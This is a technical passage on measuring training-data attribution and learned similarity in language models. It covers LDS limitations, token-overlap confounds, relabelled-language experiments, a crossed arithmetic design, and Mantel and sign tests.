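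Vary and colleagues estimated the noise from as few as two runs per subset and corrected for it. This reproduced the usual five-run score with two to five times fewer training runs. They also corrected a bias that comes from using few subsets. With that correction, 32 subsets gave as accurate an estimate as 96 did without it.

The score is also limited because it adds up the effects of individual examples. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) gives an example with four groups of training data, where a behaviour appears only if the subset includes group 1 or 2 and also group 3 or 4. By symmetry, all four groups should have the same attribution score, so every subset of two groups has the same sum. Equal scores therefore cannot predict that groups 1 and 3 together produce the behaviour while groups 1 and 2 do not.

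Even a high LDS would not validate a map of learned mechanisms. A shared row is a real cause of influence, so a score that relies on overlap can predict retraining well. For example, Yeh and colleagues' word-overlap control did fairly well on their deletion tests. Correcting for the overlap may lower the LDS while improving the map.

Zhang and colleagues found something similar with untrained networks, whose TRAK, TracIn and influence-function scores all had an LDS above zero. One of their datasets contained only cats and dogs. A random subset with a few more cats will tend to make "cat" a more likely prediction, so a score that merely gave +1 for a matching label and −1 for a different one could predict some of the variation. They also tried to predict the outputs of a fine-tuned GPT-2 model. TRAK scores from the model before fine-tuning had an LDS of 0.182, against 0.161 for scores from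 the fine-tuned model itself. (The earlier model had already learned a great deal of English, so this is not an untrained control.)

They add that LDS evaluates a method for a type of model and training procedure, not for one trained network. This suits Mlodozeniec and colleagues, who want to predict the distribution of outcomes over training runs. However, a map usually describes a single trained network.

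Retraining can reveal more about mechanisms if the researcher removes only texts that share no tokens with the test sentence. In a model with untied embeddings, these texts can't influence the test sentence directly through a shared embedding row. If removing the highest-scoring of them hurts performance on the test sentence more than removing random ones of similar length and word frequency, the score reflects an effect that depends on the parameters all texts use. The researcher also needs to control for overlap in output rows.

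### Relabelled and duplicated languages

Giving the same language two sets of symbols separates a symbol from its function more cleanly. K, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual BERT*, created "Fake-English" by adding a constant to the code of every character in English text. Fake-English has the same grammar and word frequencies as English but shares no tokens with any other language in the experiment.

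Researchers pretrained BERT models on two languages at a time, trained them in one language to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and tested them in the other. Replacing English with Fake-English lowered accuracy only from 72.3% to 70.9% in Spanish, from 60.1% to 59.6% in Hindi and from 66.4% to 65.7% in Russian. A model trained on the task in Fake-English scored 77.5% in real English, almost the same as its 78.0% in Fake-English.

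Word order mattered more than shared tokens. Thoroughly scrambling both languages during pretraining lowered Spanish accuracy by a further eight points. When K and colleagues replaced the second language with random words drawn at their natural frequencies, accuracy fell to about 35%, close to guessing. The models had learned something about language structure that carried over without shared rows.

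Kallini and colleagues found nearly the opposite with the same kind of test. Separating the vocabularies lowered their English–Spanish model's score by 32 points. The two studies differ in things such as architecture, training text and whether the model predicts hidden words or the next word, and neither isolates why their results differ. Removing shared words may leave other shared parameters in place. *Identifying Elements Essential for BERT's Multilinguality* (2020) found that shared position embeddings also help a model connect two languages.

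In *The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation*, Schäfer, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) trained small GPT-2-style models either on English and a clone of English with its own vocabulary, or on English and French. They then measured gradient similarity directly, as the cosine between the gradients for matching texts in the two languages, averaged over the model's components. The table also shows perplexity, a measure of prediction error in which lower is better. "Alone" means a model trained only on the second language's share of the data.

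| Second language | Share of data | Vocabulary | Perplexity alone | Perplexity with English | Gradient cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English clone | 50% | Separate | 25.3 | 26.1 | 0.07 |
| English clone | 10% | Separate | 48.4 | 32.8 | 0.53 |
| French | 50% | Separate | 18.4 | 19.4 | 0.04 |
| French | 50% | Merged | 18.4 | 19.0 | 0.17 |
| French | 10% | Separate | 34.1 | 31.9 | 0.05 |
| French | 10% | Merged | 34.1 | 29.0 | 0.14 |

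The clone results are good evidence that gradient similarity can detect learned similarity. With equal amounts of data, English did not help the model predict the clone, and the cosine was close to zero. When the clone was rare, English helped a great deal and the cosine rose to 0.53. In both cases the matching texts had no tokens in common and the architecture was the same, so an untrained model would give the same expected cosine for both, and the difference must come from training.

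The French results are harder to interpret. Merging the vocabularies raised the cosine from 0.04 to 0.17 at equal shares, but barely improved the predictions. Among the models with merged vocabularies, the cosine was slightly higher where English did not help French than where it helped a lot. Schäfer and colleagues suggest that merging aligns the two languages better. But parallel texts in English and French also share names, numbers and word fragments, which would raise the cosine even before training, and the study has no untrained control to measure this effect.

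In this experiment, activation similarity would have been a poor measure of whether one language helped the other. In the fourth layer of the model trained on equal shares of English and its clone, matching tokens had an average cosine of 0.88, although neither language helped the other. The average was 0.96 for the unequal split. Matching tokens also had the same position in both texts, which could have raised these figures, and there is no baseline for unrelated tokens.

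In a companion experiment in *On the Effect of (Near) Duplicate Subwords in Language Modelling*, Schäfer, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) duplicated every token in the vocabulary and chose one of the two copies at random each time the token appeared, mixing the copies within each text. The model needed about 17% more data to reach the same performance as a model without duplicates. The two copies' embedding rows started out unrelated but ended with an average cosine similarity of about 0.8, with even higher values for frequent tokens.

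They then fine-tuned this model on a set of language tasks using only one copy of each token, with the embeddings frozen. Accuracy was 71% on both that copy and the one left out of fine-tuning. The two copies shared no embedding rows, so the model had learned to treat them alike.

In the clone experiment, by contrast, matching rows had an average cosine of only 0.02 when the languages had equal shares. Whether a network learns a common mechanism therefore depends on whether the two sets of symbols appear in the same contexts and in what proportions, as well as on whether the vocabularies are separate.

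Ordinary vocabularies contain near-duplicate tokens too, such as "now" and "Now". These pairs had an average cosine of about 0.4 in the companion experiment. A paraphrase test that checks only for identical tokens would miss them.

The newest of these experiments, *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* (2026), tests whether grammatical rules learned in one language carry over to another. It compares full token overlap, 1,000 shared tokens and no shared tokens. Intermediate conditions are useful because a few shared tokens may have a large effect. In the clone experiment, sharing even a small part of the vocabulary improved predictions considerably.

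### A crossed design for arithmetic

Arithmetic allows a more complete test because the researcher controls both the vocabulary and the operation. The published arithmetic experiment by Adam and colleagues always changed the two together. Changing each one separately would separate their effects.

Take problems with two numbers from 1 to 96, modulo 97, and divide them into groups A and B. Each problem starts with a marker for its group. The design has three factors:

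- **Operation.** Either both groups use addition, or group A uses addition and group B uses division.
- **Vocabulary.** Either both groups use the same embedding and output rows for numbers, or group B has its own, with independent random starting values.
- **Training.** The researcher measures similarity at random initialisation and again once the network solves both groups of problems.

This requires four kinds of trained network. The untrained measurements need no extra training, only a saved copy of the starting weights.

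The comparison always takes one problem from each group, so the markers never match. The two problems have the same first number but different second numbers and answers, for example 5 and 8 in group A and 5 and 20 in group B. (In the version with division, the answers are 13 and 73.) Both problems use the same embedding row for 5 if the groups share a vocabulary, and different rows if the vocabularies are separate. Leaving out zero avoids divisions of zero, which all have the same answer.

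The next table shows what each explanation predicts. In this illustration, a shared row adds 0.1 to the similarity score before training and 0.3 afterwards, and a common learned mechanism adds 0.2. Each score has the score for different operations and separate vocabularies at the same stage of training subtracted from it. This removes the effect of shared positions.

| Operation | Vocabulary | Network | Only overlap | Only learned similarity | Mixture | Mixture after a successful correction |
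|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Shared | Untrained | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Same | Shared | Trained | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Same | Separate | Untrained | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Same | Separate | Trained | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Different | Shared | Untrained | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Different | Shared | Trained | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Different | Separate | Untrained | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Different | Separate | Trained | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

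Trained networks with different operations and a shared vocabulary show whether a correction removes enough. Subtracting the untrained score would leave them with a score of 0.2, the same as a real common mechanism produces with separate vocabularies. Trained networks with the same operation show whether the correction removes too much. Their score must stay at 0.2 with separate vocabularies, where there is no overlap to correct, and must not fall below 0.2 with a shared vocabulary.

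The predictions assume, perhaps wrongly, that networks learn a common mechanism if and only if the operation is the same. The clone experiment suggests that a network may learn addition twice if each group has its own symbols. Addition and division might also share some steps, such as moving both numbers to the position where the network computes the answer. Shared rows may also encourage the network to learn a common mechanism, in which case the two same-operation cells should not be equal after correction.

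The design therefore needs a separate measure of what the groups have in common. One option is to train a network on only part of group B, with and without group A, and compare its accuracy on the remaining group B problems. If accuracy is higher with group A, the network has applied something it learned from group A to group B. Varying group B's share of the data, as in the clone experiment, should produce networks in which the two groups have more or less in common. A successful correction would give scores that rise and fall with this gain in accuracy, whichever vocabulary the network uses.

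A third vocabulary condition could separate the direct path from the indirect one. Group B again has its own rows, but each starts as an exact copy of the corresponding row in group A. The groups share no rows for numbers, but in an untrained network the layers above receive identical vectors for each number. Any increase in similarity over the condition with independent starting rows must therefore come through the indirect path.

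### Permuting inputs and repeating the training

A large similarity matrix can make weak evidence look strong because, as in the regression, the pairs are not independent. One unusual text affects every pair it belongs to.

Suppose each of 100 inputs is assigned a random number, and a matrix scores each of the 4,950 pairs by adding the numbers of its two inputs. A second matrix is built the same way from unrelated random numbers. The correlation between the two matrices has mean zero and a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{100} = 0.1$. A test that treats all the pairs as independent would use a standard error of $1/\sqrt{4950} \approx 0.014$, which would place an ordinary chance correlation of 0.1 seven standard errors from zero. Text length could cause this pattern, since it affects every pair in which a text appears.

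The Mantel test, which the statistician Nathan Mantel introduced in 1967 to study clusters of disease, deals with this by shuffling whole inputs. To test whether the similarity scores match a second matrix, such as one showing which texts have the same topic, the researcher proceeds as follows:

1. Correlate the entries above the diagonals of the two matrices.
2. Put the inputs of one matrix in a random order, moving each input's row and column together, and calculate the correlation again.
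3. Repeat this $B$ times, and count the number $b$ of shuffled correlations at least as large as the original.
4. Report $p = (1+b)/(1+B)$.

Shuffling individual entries would destroy the dependence between pairs that share an input. Shuffling whole inputs preserves it.

A small $p$ makes chance an unlikely explanation but does not rule out overlap, because the shuffle breaks the link between scores and shared words as well as the link between scores and topics. Restricting the shuffle can help. In an arithmetic network with different operations and a shared vocabulary, one could swap only problems with the same pair of numbers, such as 5 + 8 and 5 ÷ 8. This leaves every match between input numbers unchanged, so a small $p$ would show that the scores depend on something else, such as the operation, its marker or the answers.

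Permuting the inputs does not show whether another training run would give the same result. *f-INE* (2025) finds that influence scores for the same data can be inconsistent across random seeds, the numbers that determine a network's starting weights and the order of its training data. The unit of replication in the crossed design is therefore the trained network, not the pair of problems. For each seed, the researcher calculates one difference, such as that between the corrected scores for same-operation and different-operation pairs, and tests whether the differences are consistent across seeds. If the difference has the same sign for all five of five seeds, a two-sided sign test gives $p = 0.06$. If it has the same sign for all ten of ten seeds, the test gives $p = 0.002$.
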